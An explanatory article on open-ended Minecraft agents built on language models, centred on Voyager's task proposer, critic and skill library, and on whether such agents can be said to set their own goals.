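# Automatic curricula and skill libraries in open-ended Minecraft agents

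## Minecraft, language-model agents and the question of whose goals they pursue

Minecraft is a video game in which players explore a world built of cubic blocks, collect raw materials and turn them into tools, shelters and machines. The Swedish company Mojang released the full version in 2011, and it is now the best-selling video game. Since 2023 researchers have also used it to study AI programs that propose their own next task, write code to carry it out, check the result and keep the working code for reuse. *VOYAGER* (2023), by Wang, Xie and colleagues, introduced Voyager, the model for this design. Voyager proposes tasks such as mining coal or building a furnace under a general instruction to discover as many different things as it can. Whether the goals it pursues are its own, its designers' or something in between is disputed.

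### A game without a required end

The game generates each new world from a random starting number, and the terrain extends about 30 million blocks in every direction. In survival mode, a player starts with nothing and must find food and shelter and gather or make everything else. The game has no required goal, but players can choose to fight a final opponent, the Ender Dragon, which lives in a separate dimension called the End. To reach it, a player builds a portal to another dimension, the Nether, brings back materials from the creatures there, and uses them to find and open a second portal in an underground stronghold. Killing the dragon brings up the closing credits, after which the player can keep playing.

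Minecraft sets no goal, but players generally have to progress from wood to stone, iron and diamond in that order, a sequence called the tech tree. The recipe in *SoMi-ToM* (2025), a benchmark in which several agents craft items together, begins with three logs, each of which yields four planks. Four planks make a crafting table, the block on which players assemble larger items. Two more make four sticks, and three planks with two of those sticks make a wooden pickaxe, which can mine stone. Three pieces of stone and the two remaining sticks make a stone pickaxe, which can mine iron ore. In *VistaWise* (2025), which describes another Minecraft agent, the remaining steps are to smelt the ore into ingots in a stone furnace, make an iron pickaxe from ingots and sticks, and use it to mine diamonds. The Minecraft Wiki explains that certain ores yield nothing when mined with too weak a pickaxe,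 so a player cannot skip a step except through lucky finds in chests.

The same task can therefore be hopeless, useful or pointless depending on when an agent attempts it. Mining iron is hopeless with empty hands, sensible with a stone pickaxe, and a waste of time for an agent that already has a chest full of ingots. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes to reach a diamond, which *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) equates to 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and an agent that acts at random will not complete a sequence that long by chance. The order of tasks can matter a lot even in a far simpler setting. In *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017), an agent had to find a target in Minecraft rooms separated by walls and lava. It made no progress when it trained only on the hardest layout, which had four rooms, but learned that layout to an acceptable level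 after working up through easier ones.

### An agent whose model does not change

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes how a surrounding program turns the model into an agent by putting it in a feedback loop with an environment. The program converts observations into text and uses the model's replies to choose actions. The term "language-model agent" refers to this whole arrangement and leaves open whether it has purposes of its own.

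In Minecraft, the loop usually runs through Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library for controlling a player from code. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes agents that play by writing short programs, without seeing pixels or pressing keys. A program might make the player walk to certain coordinates and mine every iron ore within 16 blocks. The agent runs the program, reads a text report of its position, health, inventory and any error, and writes the next one.

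Voyager uses GPT-4 only through prompts. The model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how it responds, stay the same throughout the game. Whatever the agent learns must therefore be stored outside the model, as text or code, and the surrounding program has to put the relevant part back into the prompt when it is needed.

Psychologists distinguish memory for facts from procedural memory, which is memory for how to do things, and *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) treats a language agent's stored skills as procedural memory. Further training can also put know-how into a model's weights, but *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) points out that nobody can then inspect it or take it apart. If the skill is instead stored outside the weights as a written procedure, a person can read it, correct one line, or delete it.

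The external store can make a large difference even to very capable models. Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents*, ran the same models in Minecraft with and without a memory kept in files. On a task with 24 milestones that ends with the Ender Dragon, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached an average of 6.3 milestones without the memory and 16 with it. The files held images, locations and notes as well as procedures, so the gain cannot be attributed to stored code alone. One stored procedure was a small program for cutting a descending staircase in a given compass direction. The agent wrote it after cutting a staircase by hand, then called it 60 times.

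### Where automatic curricula and skill libraries came from

Voyager combines two older ideas, the automatic curriculum and the skill library. An automatic curriculum is a sequence of tasks generated during the run to suit what the agent has and can do. A skill library is a searchable collection of programs that each carry out one task and can be called by later programs.

Voyager's curriculum draws on novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed in 2008. Evolutionary algorithms usually rank candidate solutions by how close they come to a target, but novelty search ranks them by how much their behavior differs from behavior the search has already produced. In mazes with dead ends near the exit, it found the way out more reliably than rewarding closeness to the exit did, because rewarding closeness drew candidates into the dead ends. Wang and colleagues call Voyager's curriculum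 an "in-context form" of novelty search, meaning that a prompt replaces the algorithm. The resemblance is loose, since Lehman and Stanley's method computes a distance between behaviors, whereas Voyager relies on GPT-4 to judge what would be new, given a list of the tasks the agent has completed and failed.

A task can be new to an agent and still be too hard for it to learn. Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in Minecraft in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, to train an agent to fetch any of 107 items on request. When they chose the items at random, the agent learned to fetch only 17, even though they counted an item as learned at a success rate of 5%.

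A common remedy is to practice tasks with a middling success rate, on the view that these are neither hopeless nor mastered. Kanitscheider and colleagues argue against it. Suppose an agent starts in a jungle one time in five. Its success rate for jungle planks can never exceed 20%, however well it plays, and a rule that looks for middling rates would go on drilling a task with nothing left to teach. They track the change in the success rate instead. For each item the method keeps a running average that follows recent results closely, $p_{\text{fast}}$, and a smoother one that lags behind it, $p_{\text{slow}}$. Learning progress is the gap between them:

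$$LP = |p_{\text{fast}} - p_{\text{slow}}|$$

An item's score depends on how much the agent's success rate for it is changing. An item scores zero if the agent never obtains it, always obtains it, or obtains it at a rate that has settled, as eventually happens with jungle planks. After an adjustment that favors items with low success rates, about 90% of practice goes to the fifth of items with the highest scores. Because the formula ignores the sign of the change, an item the agent is forgetting also scores highly, so the agent practices it again.

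With this curriculum the agent learned 82 items, but the choice of tasks accounts for only part of the gain. While tasks were still chosen at random, a bonus reward for obtaining items the agent had not yet mastered had already raised the total from 17 to about 70. Each figure comes from a single run, since one run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors. Who wrote the tasks matters more for Voyager. Kanitscheider and colleagues drew up the list of items and a sampling rule picked from it, so nobody would credit the agent with choosing its goals. Voyager has no such list. Its task proposer, the part of the agent that names the next task, writes it in words.

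The skill library has its roots in the options framework, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh set out in 1999 so that reinforcement-learning agents could treat a long stretch of behavior as one choice. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of skill libraries, starts from this framework. An option is a triple $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$, where $I$ is the set of situations in which it can start, $\pi$ is the rule for acting while it runs, and $\beta$ is the condition for stopping. For example, an option for smelting iron could start when the agent has ore, fuel and a furnace. Its rule would be to load the furnace and wait, and it would stop when the ingot is in the inventory. The agent could then choose to smelt iron without planning every movement involved.

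DreamCoder, a system that Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, builds a library from its own solutions. It writes short programs to solve a batch of problems, then searches those programs for recurring fragments. It names each useful fragment and adds it to the language in which it writes its next programs, so a solution that would have been long and hard to find becomes short. Voyager uses a simpler method, storing a program once its critic, a language-model call that judges whether a task has been completed, approves the result. Later programs can then call the stored one. Li distinguishes ten ways of changing a library, among them merging, splitting and pruning, and gives Voyager as an example of adding.

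Storing skills as programs also helps avoid a weakness of trained networks, which can lose skills they stop practicing. When Kanitscheider and colleagues tested a curriculum that rewarded only gains in performance, the agent practiced collecting items found on the surface, lost most of its ability to fetch items from underground, and had to relearn it later. A program saved in a file stays the same while the agent works on other tasks, which Wang and colleagues count among the library's benefits.

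### Tasks, goals and standing instructions

A task is a single piece of work whose completion can be checked, such as crafting a shield. A goal is an outcome that an agent pursues by taking up tasks and dropping them when they no longer help. Discussions of these agents often use the two terms interchangeably. A standing instruction is a general directive from the designer that stays in the prompt throughout a run, whatever the current task. It may state a goal or only prescribe a way of working.

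The run that Faldor and colleagues describe separates the agents' goal, standing instructions and tasks. The four agents' goal, given in a one-paragraph objective, was to defeat the Ender Dragon. Their standing instructions, which the same agents receive in any environment, were to verify the result of each action, build reusable tools, record lessons in a shared memory and report honestly. The agents chose their own tasks. The researchers supplied no curriculum, skill library or division of labor, and the agents worked out for themselves that one should scout for food and another go underground for diamonds. They killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. Two community projects had reported dragon kills shortly before, one with 37 ready-made high-level tools and the other in a preselected world on the game's Peaceful setting.

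The origin of that team's goal is clear because the researchers wrote it down. Voyager is a harder case, because its instruction to "discover as many diverse things as possible" describes no state of the world in which the agent would be finished and leaves open whether to go after sand, sheep or iron. Wang and colleagues call this instruction the "overarching goal" and the tasks that GPT-4 proposes under it "self-driven goals". Reinforcement learning uses the word differently. For Kanitscheider and colleagues, a task's reward function defines its goal, which makes the goal that of whoever wrote the reward function.

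Some researchers describe agents that propose their own tasks as autotelic, meaning built to generate, pursue and master their own goals. But choosing tasks may not amount to setting goals. A surveyor sent to map a coast chooses each day's route, yet the survey still belongs to whoever commissioned it. Arguments about whether an AI system is a tool or an agent often depend on this distinction, because a tool serves its user's goals, while an agent in the stronger sense has its own, which may conflict with the user's. If proposing tasks is enough to have goals of one's own, a program built on GPT-4 in 2023 already had them. Otherwise, much of what looks like self-direction is delegated work, and its goals come from the instructions the agent was given.

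Stored skills may also affect an agent's behavior over a long run. Li treats the library as part of the agent's state: experience changes the library, which then changes what the agent does next. Nineteen minutes into the dragon run, one of the agents posted a warning about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting function, and a helper function with the fix turned up in 655 programs written by all four agents. That fix was sound, but a faulty one could have spread the same way. A library may also affect which tasks an agent proposes, so two copies of an agent with the same model and standing instruction could come to pursue different goals because they had stored different skills.

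## How Voyager chooses tasks and stores skills

Voyager uses separate language-model calls to propose tasks, write code and check results. Wang and colleagues give the order of the calls in a page of pseudocode and print the full prompts, so readers can trace where a task comes from and how much of it the designers decided in advance.

### The loop

Voyager takes up one task at a time and goes through the same steps for each:

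1. Voyager collects a description of the agent's current state and the lists of tasks it has completed and failed.
2. The task proposer, a call to GPT-4, names one task.
3. Voyager searches the skill library for stored programs that might help.
4. A second GPT-4 call writes a JavaScript program for the task, and the agent runs it in the game.
5. The critic, a third GPT-4 call, judges whether the agent has completed the task.
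6. If the critic rejects the result, Voyager returns to the search in step 3, taking along the messages, errors and advice from the failed attempt. It allows four attempts in all.
7. If the critic approves, the program goes into the skill library and the task onto the list of completed tasks. After four rejections the task goes onto the list of failed tasks, and the library stays as it was.

The pseudocode has no condition for ending this loop, so the agent keeps taking on tasks until someone stops it. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues limited each run to 160 prompting iterations, each of which is one round of writing and running code. That allows 160 tasks if every first attempt succeeds, but only 40 if every task uses all four of its attempts.

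Voyager starts a new conversation with GPT-4 for each call. It sends one message with general instructions and one with the agent's current situation, and leaves out earlier exchanges to save text. The task proposer therefore receives the two lists of past tasks, the agent's inventory and a description of the surroundings, but not its reasons for suggesting earlier tasks.

The task proposer's prompt does not include the skill library. A stored program can influence the next task only by helping the agent finish tasks and collect items that the prompt describes. However, the prompt's list of completed tasks is nearly an index of the library, because Voyager adds to both at the same time.

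### What the designers ask of the task proposer

In the task proposer's prompt, GPT-4 is an assistant who tells a Minecraft player what to do next. The player's "ultimate goal" combines the standing instruction to discover diverse things with completing as wide a variety of tasks as possible and becoming "the best Minecraft player in the world". Wang and colleagues wrote the prompt in the first person, as though the player were speaking, and the first of their eight rules is that GPT-4 should act as the player's mentor. The player is fictional, and GPT-4's answer goes to the call that writes the code.

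Under the prompt's rules, the task proposer should be specific about what to collect, craft or kill, and should answer with a single short phrase such as "Mine [quantity] [block]" or "Craft [quantity] [item]". A task should not be too hard for the player's current resources and skills. It should also be "novel and interesting", which means looking for rare resources, making better equipment and discovering new things. The proposer may repeat a task only when the player needs more of something for a harder one.

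The last two rules prohibit certain tasks. GPT-4 must not suggest building or digging a shelter, even at night, because the player wants to explore and not stay in one place. It should also avoid any task whose success does not show in the player's status, and Wang and colleagues exclude building, placing, planting and trading entirely. One of their examples of a bad task is placing four torches, because confirming it would require looking at the screen.

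These rules make "diverse things" much narrower than it sounds. They tell the task proposer to avoid building, which is the main thing many people do in Minecraft, as well as farming and trading with villagers, which take up most of some players' time. That leaves mining, crafting, smelting, cooking, fighting and equipping items. Within that range, the request for better materials and the goal of being the best player favor progress along the tech tree over, say, collecting every kind of flower. The prompt is therefore partly responsible for Voyager's progression from wood to stone to iron.

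GPT-4 does not always follow the rules. *Minecraft Gameplay And Voyager Seed Skills Research* (2026), a developer's survey of the prompts and skill libraries released with Voyager, lists a program called plantOakSapling, which suggests that GPT-4 proposed a planting task despite the rules and that the task passed the critic. The pseudocode has no step that checks proposals against the rules, so Voyager relies on GPT-4 to follow them.

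Voyager also prompts GPT-4 to reason about the player's progress before naming a task, and the prompt includes one example answer. In the example, the reasoning is that the inventory is empty, so the player should chop down a tree, and the task is to obtain a wood log.

### What the task proposer knows about the game

The rest of the prompt describes the agent's current situation. It covers the agent's inventory, equipment, position, health and hunger, the time of day, and the biome (the type of landscape, such as desert or snowy plains). It also lists the blocks and creatures within 32 blocks of the agent, other blocks the agent has seen recently, and the contents of any chests it has opened. Unopened chests appear as unknown, with a standing suggestion to look inside.

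Voyager does not supply all this from the start. Wang and colleagues use a warm-up schedule that adds information as the agent completes more tasks:

| Tasks completed | Information added to the prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 | Core inventory (logs, planks, sticks, dirt, coal, crafting table, furnace, pickaxes, swords and axes), equipment, nearby blocks, position |
| 5 | Nearby creatures |
| 7 | Full inventory |
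| 10 | Other blocks seen recently, biome |
| 15 | Health, hunger, time of day, questions and answers about the game |

The schedule for adding information to the prompt is meant to start the agent on basic skills before more varied ones. GPT-4 is unlikely to suggest hunting a pig as the second task, for example, when the prompt lists no creatures. The prompt also leaves out health and time of day until the agent has completed 15 tasks, so before then GPT-4 can't distinguish an agent close to death at midnight from a healthy one at noon if their belongings and surroundings match. Wang and colleagues set these thresholds by hand and used the same ones in all their experiments, so the automatic curriculum depends partly on a schedule that does not adapt to the agent.

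The questions and answers in the last row come from GPT-3.5, an older model. GPT-4 cost 15 times as much, and the researchers kept it for harder work. GPT-3.5 first writes five to ten questions that might help choose a task, and attaches a concept to each, such as "creeper" or "sparse jungle". Voyager uses the concept to find the most relevant page in a collection of Minecraft wiki articles, and GPT-3.5 then answers the question using that page. Wang and colleagues say the lookup is optional because GPT-3.5 already has a good understanding of the game.

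The prompt includes a sample question about which tasks people suggest after crafting a wooden pickaxe. The answer, whether it comes from the wiki or from GPT-3.5's training, probably reflects advice that players have written for one another. The task proposer can adapt that advice to the current inventory and landscape, but it does not have to discover that stone comes after wood.

The two lists of past tasks record the agent's history. The prompt labels the second list as failed tasks that are too hard, but a task can end up there for other reasons, such as a bug that GPT-4 did not fix in four attempts. The task proposer can suggest these tasks again later.

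Chance also plays a small part in the choice of tasks. A language model's temperature setting controls how much randomness goes into choosing each next word. Wang and colleagues set it to 0 for every call except those to the task proposer, where they used 0.1 to encourage diversity. That is still low, and most of the variety between runs probably comes from the worlds the agent is placed in. In one trial, it crossed a desert and a bamboo jungle and obtained cactus, bamboo and scaffolding. In another, it spent much of its time in snow and collected snowballs, calcite and amethyst.

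### Tasks that GPT-4 does not choose

In the pseudocode, every task comes from the task proposer. *Voyager Local Implementation Insights* (2026), a set of notes by a developer looking for parts of Voyager to reuse, describes exceptions in the released code. The code fixes the first task in advance, and when the inventory is full, it assigns a clean-up task regardless of what GPT-4 might have proposed.

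The critic's prompt includes a worked example of this kind of clean-up. The task is to deposit useless items in a chest at given coordinates, and the agent fails because items still occupy 28 of its 36 inventory slots, when the target is 20. The exception is sensible, because a full inventory would otherwise seriously hinder an agent that needs to collect new things. It also means that the model did not choose every task on the list of completed tasks.

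### Writing and running a program

Once Voyager has chosen a task, GPT-3.5 writes general advice on how to carry it out. GPT-4 then writes the code from a prompt that contains this advice, the task, the agent's state and up to five skills from the library. After a failed attempt, the prompt also includes the previous program and the feedback on it. GPT-4 has to explain what went wrong and plan the task step by step before it writes the new version.

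Voyager starts from control functions that Wang and colleagues wrote by hand on top of Mineflayer, rather than from bare movements. mineBlock finds and collects a given number of blocks within 32 blocks of the agent. craftItem moves the agent to a crafting table, looks up the recipe and makes the item, and killMob attacks a creature and collects what it drops. exploreUntil sends the agent in one direction for up to a minute and checks every second whether it has found its target. Other functions place blocks, smelt items, and move items in and out of chests. The prompt includes simplified source code for most of these functions, so GPT-4 can copy their style as well as call them.

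A good deal of know-how, such as how to walk around a lake or open a furnace, is therefore built into the functions before the agent has learned anything. GPT-4 contributes a sequence of function calls that suits the task and the agent's circumstances, and most of the skills Voyager learns are sequences of this kind.

The prompt also sets rules for the code. The program should be generic and reusable because later programs will call it. It should check for the materials it needs and collect any that are missing. The prompt forbids infinite loops and recursive functions. It also forbids searching for blocks more than 32 blocks away, which it describes as cheating. GPT-4 should give the program a name that makes its task clear. The prompt also mentions that the completion check depends on the final inventory, so GPT-4 writes the code with some information about how the critic will judge it.

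Voyager then runs the JavaScript as GPT-4 wrote it. *Voyager Local Implementation Insights* rejects this on safety grounds for a different Minecraft project and chooses a fixed set of hand-written tools with checks on every call. A model limited to those tools writes no new programs, so it has nothing to add to a skill library like Voyager's.

Three kinds of feedback can follow an attempt. The first is the game's chat log, where the control functions post a message when something is missing, for example that the agent cannot make an iron chestplate because it needs seven more ingots. GPT-4 is also instructed to add its own progress messages. The second is any error from the JavaScript interpreter. In one case GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe" and got an error because Minecraft has no such item, so its next version used acacia planks to craft a wooden axe. The third is the critic's advice.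 The chat messages and errors mostly come from code that has checked something in the game, but the advice is language-model output and can be mistaken.

### How the critic decides

Voyager's tasks aren't known in advance, so a programmer can't write a success check for each one, as was possible for earlier systems. Wang and colleagues therefore also use GPT-4 to judge whether the agent succeeded. This critic receives the task, the general advice and the agent's state after the attempt, except for nearby creatures and recently seen blocks, which the researchers considered unhelpful for judging success. It outputs its reasoning, a true-or-false verdict and, if the agent failed, a suggestion for the next attempt.

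The critic has to infer what the agent did from its final state, because it receives neither the program nor a record of the agent's state before the attempt. In the worked examples in its prompt, an agent with two oak logs and two spruce logs has completed "Mine 3 wood logs", since exceeding the target counts as success. An agent that has planks, sticks and a crafting table but no pickaxe has failed to craft one, and the critic responds with the recipe. Rotten flesh in the inventory is evidence that the agent killed a zombie, and a full hunger bar is evidence that it ate.

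The critic can mistake failure for success, or success for failure, when it judges a task by the agent's inventory. Rotten flesh can suggest that the agent has just killed a zombie, but the agent may have picked it up an hour earlier. Wang and colleagues report the opposite error, in which the critic did not recognize spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. If that happens on all four attempts, Voyager discards a working program and records the task as too hard.

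The critic's reliance on text also explains the ban on building tasks. An inventory can show that the agent no longer has its planks, but not whether they now form a house. To get around this, Wang and colleagues let a person replace either the critic, by looking at the structure and telling Voyager what to correct, or the task proposer, by breaking the building project into small steps. With this help, Voyager built a house and a Nether portal.

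Voyager's task proposer is told to avoid planting tasks, but the critic's prompt includes an example of one. In the example, planting a wheat seed counts as a success if wheat and farmland appear among the nearby blocks. The critic can therefore check some planting tasks, so the rule is stricter than necessary.

### Storing and finding skills

When the critic approves a program, GPT-3.5 writes a description of the code in no more than six sentences. A separate model turns the description into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a computer can compare meanings by comparing numbers. Voyager stores the program in a database with the embedding of its description as the key.

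To find skills for a new task, Voyager combines GPT-3.5's advice on how to carry out the task with the latest feedback from the game, embeds the result, and retrieves the five skills whose keys match it best. The advice helps because a task's name often leaves out what the agent will need. "Smelt 5 raw iron" does not mention a furnace, but advice on how to do it almost certainly would. Voyager repeats the search before every attempt. If the first program fails for lack of a furnace, the message about the missing furnace becomes part of the next search, which makes a stored program for crafting furnaces more likely to turn up.

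Wang and colleagues tested the skill search on 309 samples. The relevant skill ranked first in 80.2% of them and in the top five in 96.5%, and Voyager puts all five in the prompt. Wang and colleagues do not explain how they decided which skill was relevant. The libraries were also small, since a run of 160 prompting iterations can produce at most 160 programs, so the result may not hold for a library of thousands. Even when the search finds the relevant skill, GPT-4 may ignore it or call it in a situation it was not written for.

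### An example: smelting iron

Voyager's stored program for smelting five pieces of raw iron shows how one skill builds on another. It first checks the agent's inventory for a furnace and, if there is none, calls craftFurnace, a skill already in the library. It then checks the four spaces around the agent for an empty one, places the furnace there, and calls the control function smeltItem with raw iron, coal and the number five. In the version included in GPT-4's prompt, smeltItem loads one piece of fuel and one piece of iron, waits 12 seconds, takes out the ingot and repeats, so five ingots take about a minute.

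The call to craftFurnace takes one line. Without it, GPT-4 would have had to write code to gather the stone and craft the furnace, and could have made new mistakes. Other programs also reuse skills. One for catching five fish calls craftFishingRod if the agent has no rod, and one for making planks calls mineWoodLog if it has no logs.

The smelting program also doesn't fully follow the instructions for writing code. It does not check whether the agent has raw iron or coal, although GPT-4 was not supposed to assume it had either. It also looks for a furnace only in the inventory, so it would miss one a few steps away. Missing a nearby furnace does little harm in Voyager because the agent gets its furnace and crafting table back after each program ends. In an ordinary game, a player who followed this procedure could leave furnaces all over the map. Wang and colleagues label the program smeltFiveRawIronV2,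 so it was probably not the first that Voyager stored for this task.

The "Five" in the name is also a limitation, because an agent that needs six ingots has to write a new program or run the old one twice. *Minecraft Gameplay And Voyager Seed Skills Research* lists many such skills, including mineEightCobblestone and mineTenCobblestone, and killOnePig and killTwoPigs. Voyager's prompt requires each function to take the bot as its only argument, so the agent can't write one function for mining cobblestone and pass it the number, as a human programmer normally would. Tasks also specify a quantity, so the library fills up with near-duplicates despite the request for generic code. Some skills are more flexible in other respects, such as the one for making planks, which handles seven kinds of wood.

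### Conditions of the runs

Voyager played without vision because the version of GPT-4 available to the researchers accepted only text. It also played under easier conditions than most people do. When the agent dies, Voyager revives it on the nearest ground with its inventory intact, whereas a player in the standard game drops everything and must go back for it. The agent therefore loses little by dying, and none of the task proposer's eight rules mentions danger. The released code also uses game commands to get the agent out of trouble. According to *Voyager Local Implementation Insights*, these include commands to teleport it, empty its inventory and kill it.

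Such commands work only in a world that permits cheats, and in the setup instructions published with the code, Wang and colleagues tell users to enable them. They also tell users to create a new world in Creative mode, which gives players unlimited materials, and on Peaceful difficulty, which keeps hostile monsters away. These settings can hardly have applied to the agent throughout the experiments, because it had to gather its own materials and monitor its hunger, and it collected rotten flesh, gunpowder and ender pearls, which players usually get by killing monsters.

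Voyager saves its progress in a folder, and a user can resume a stopped run by pointing it to that folder. A user can also load only the skill library from an earlier run and supply a task. GPT-4 then breaks the task into smaller goals, and the agent works through them with the skills it already has. This mode does not use the task proposer, and Wang and colleagues do not count it as learning. They warn that GPT-4's breakdown is sometimes illogical and suggest running it again if it looks wrong.

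In The Decoder's *Minecraft bot Voyager programs itself using GPT-4*, Jim Fan, an Nvidia researcher who advised the project, describes running code as Voyager's "training" and the collected skills as its "trained model". The comparison works for the ability to carry out tasks, because a new run can load the saved skills. It works less well for the choice of tasks, which depends on GPT-4, the prompt and the record of what the agent has done so far.

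### Proposals for things that do not exist

The task proposer sometimes proposes impossible tasks. Wang and colleagues mention a "copper sword" and a "copper chestplate", neither of which was in the game at the time. Minecraft did have copper ore and copper ingots, and players could make swords and chestplates from iron and gold. GPT-4 seems to have extended this pattern to copper. Its code contains similar errors, such as using cobblestone as furnace fuel and calling control functions that didn't exist.

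Voyager limits the effort lost on an impossible task by giving up after four attempts. A program that tries to craft a copper sword, for example, produces an error, and if GPT-4 finds no way around it, the task goes on the list of failed tasks. That list doesn't separate impossible tasks from those that were merely too difficult, so the task proposer could suggest the sword again once the agent has better equipment. Retrying makes sense for a difficult task but would waste four more attempts on an impossible one.

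Minecraft has since added the copper sword and copper chestplate that GPT-4 proposed. GamesBeat's *The Copper Age update* reported that Mojang had scheduled the copper-themed update for September 30, 2025. Minecraft's page on the update, *The Copper Age*, lists both items and describes copper as an equipment tier between stone and iron. GPT-4's proposals would therefore be valid tasks in the current game, though they remain impossible in version 1.19, which Wang and colleagues used to test Voyager.

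## The view that the agent sets its own goals

Wang and colleagues describe Voyager as an agent that directs itself. They say it seeks out new tasks "in a self-driven manner", follows a curriculum driven by curiosity, and makes discoveries "without human intervention". They contrast it with earlier Minecraft agents, for which a person supplied the task and a language model only broke it into steps. In a 2023 lecture, Yuqi Xie, who co-wrote the Voyager paper, described the older arrangement, in which a supervisor gives the agent a task, praises it for finishing and hands it the next one. Xie then asked why the agent should not propose the task itself. NVIDIA's *A Mine-Blowing Breakthrough*, a page about an interview with Jim Fan, draws a similar contrast with agents programmed for one objective, such as beating a game as quickly as possible.

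These phrases could simply mean that nobody has to type in the next task. The stronger claim is that Voyager has self-set goals, meaning goals it adopts on its own account and not to carry out an instruction. Defending that claim requires a definition of a goal and an account of what it takes to choose one. Researchers who study autotelic agents had worked out both before Voyager appeared.

### Goals in the theory of autotelic agents

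The word "autotelic" comes from the Greek for "self" and "end". Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, model such agents on children, who invent problems for themselves and can tell when they have solved them. From psychology they take a definition of a goal as a mental representation of something in the future that an organism is committed to approaching or avoiding. They then restate it in a form that a program can use:

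$$g = (z_g, R_g)$$

Here $z_g$ is a compact representation of the goal, such as a sentence, an image or a set of coordinates. $R_g$ is the goal-achievement function, which takes the state of the world and returns a score for how well it meets the goal. Without $R_g$, the agent could not distinguish success from failure. If the goal is to stand at a certain spot, $z_g$ holds the coordinates, and $R_g$ might return 1 when the agent is within one block of them and 0 otherwise. If the goal is to make a furnace, $z_g$ could be the words "craft a furnace", and $R_g$ would check the inventory for one.

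In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer specifies the possible states $S$, the actions $A$, the rules $T$ by which actions change states, the starting conditions $\rho_0$ and a reward function $R$ that scores the agent. An autotelic agent gets all of these except $R$. Besides learning how to act, it must also work out how to represent goals, which goals are valid, which one to pursue next, and how to score its own success.

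Colas and colleagues call any agent autotelic if it selects its own goals, even if its designers provide the representations, the range of valid goals and the scoring. By that standard, Kanitscheider and colleagues' Minecraft agent would also qualify if the rule for sampling from their list of items counts as part of the agent.

That proviso matters, as Colas and colleagues' own example shows. Agent57, a reinforcement-learning program, chooses at the start of each training episode how much weight to give to exploring and how much to the game's rewards. Its creators presented this as reward shaping, separate from the agent, and did not mention goals. Colas and colleagues point out that one can treat the weighting as a goal and the mechanism that picks it as part of the agent. Agent57 then becomes autotelic without any change to its code. On this theory, whether an agent chooses its own goals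 depends partly on where an observer places the agent's boundary.

### Learning progress as a rule for choosing goals

Colas and colleagues review several rules for choosing among goals, including a preference for middling difficulty, a preference for novelty, and learning progress, the measure that Kanitscheider and colleagues used. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, define learning progress as the improvement in an agent's chance of success that further practice would bring. Since the agent cannot know this in advance, it looks back instead and compares its present chance of success, $P_t(g)$, with the chance it had $k$ practice episodes earlier:

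$$ALP(g) = |P_t(g) - P_{t-k}(g)|$$

The A stands for "absolute", because the formula, like Kanitscheider and colleagues', ignores the sign of the change. Its use rests on the assumption that recent progress is a sign of more to come. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) gives theoretical support for a similar assumption about finding shorter descriptions of data. It proves that the probability of another improvement falls exponentially with the time since the last one.

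Suppose an agent has five goals and divides its practice in proportion to learning progress. The figures below are invented.

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Present success rate | Learning progress | Share of practice | Share if the agent also favors weak goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect a log | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Make a stone pickaxe | 30% | 60% | 0.30 | 60% | 49% |
| Smelt iron | 5% | 15% | 0.10 | 20% | 35% |
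| Kill a zombie | 70% | 60% | 0.10 | 20% | 16% |
| Mine a diamond | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The last column uses a variant that Colas and colleagues report, in which the value of a goal is $(1 - SR) \times LP$, where $SR$ is the current success rate. Smelting iron scores $0.85 \times 0.10 = 0.085$ and the stone pickaxe scores $0.40 \times 0.30 = 0.12$, so iron gets a larger share than before.

The agent gets no practice at mining diamonds under either rule. It has never succeeded, so it shows no progress, and without practice it will never succeed. Gaven and colleagues therefore have their agent choose all its goals at random at first, and eventually one in five. In the example, choosing one goal in five at random would give diamonds 4% of the practice.

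Learning progress gives a definite meaning to the idea that a choice belongs to the agent. The designer writes the formula, but its inputs come from the agent's successes and failures, so two agents with the same formula and different histories will practice different things. People may choose in a similar way. Gaven and colleagues cite several experiments in which participants who were free to pick among activities tracked their own progress and used it to decide what to do next.

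### How far Voyager fits the theory

In Voyager, the task serves as $z_g$ and the critic serves as $R_g$, even for tasks that nobody listed in advance. Like the methods that Colas and colleagues review, the critic can score only goals whose completion shows in a single state. Their example of a goal that this excludes is "jump twice", which requires a record of what happened over time.

In Voyager, GPT-4's knowledge of Minecraft and the rules in the prompt determine which tasks count as valid, with occasional mistakes such as proposing a copper sword. The task proposer picks the next task, which is all that Colas and colleagues require for the label, and that task determines what the agent does. The skill library also fits their definition of a skill as a goal together with a way of reaching it, since Voyager stores each program with a description of what it does.

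Voyager fits the theory less well where the theory requires learning. A fully autotelic agent would get better at inventing, choosing and scoring goals as it gained experience. Voyager's task proposer and critic both call a model that does not change, using prompts that people wrote. The proposals do respond to the growing lists of completed and failed tasks, but the critic uses the same prompt for every task.

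Voyager also does not measure learning progress. It records each task as completed or failed, and since it normally moves on after one success, it has no success rates to compare. GPT-4 has to estimate what the agent could manage next from the inventory and the lists of completed and failed tasks. It can use knowledge that success rates don't contain, such as that a furnace makes iron tools possible. But Voyager cannot distinguish a reliable skill from one that worked once by luck, as an agent that kept testing its skills would.

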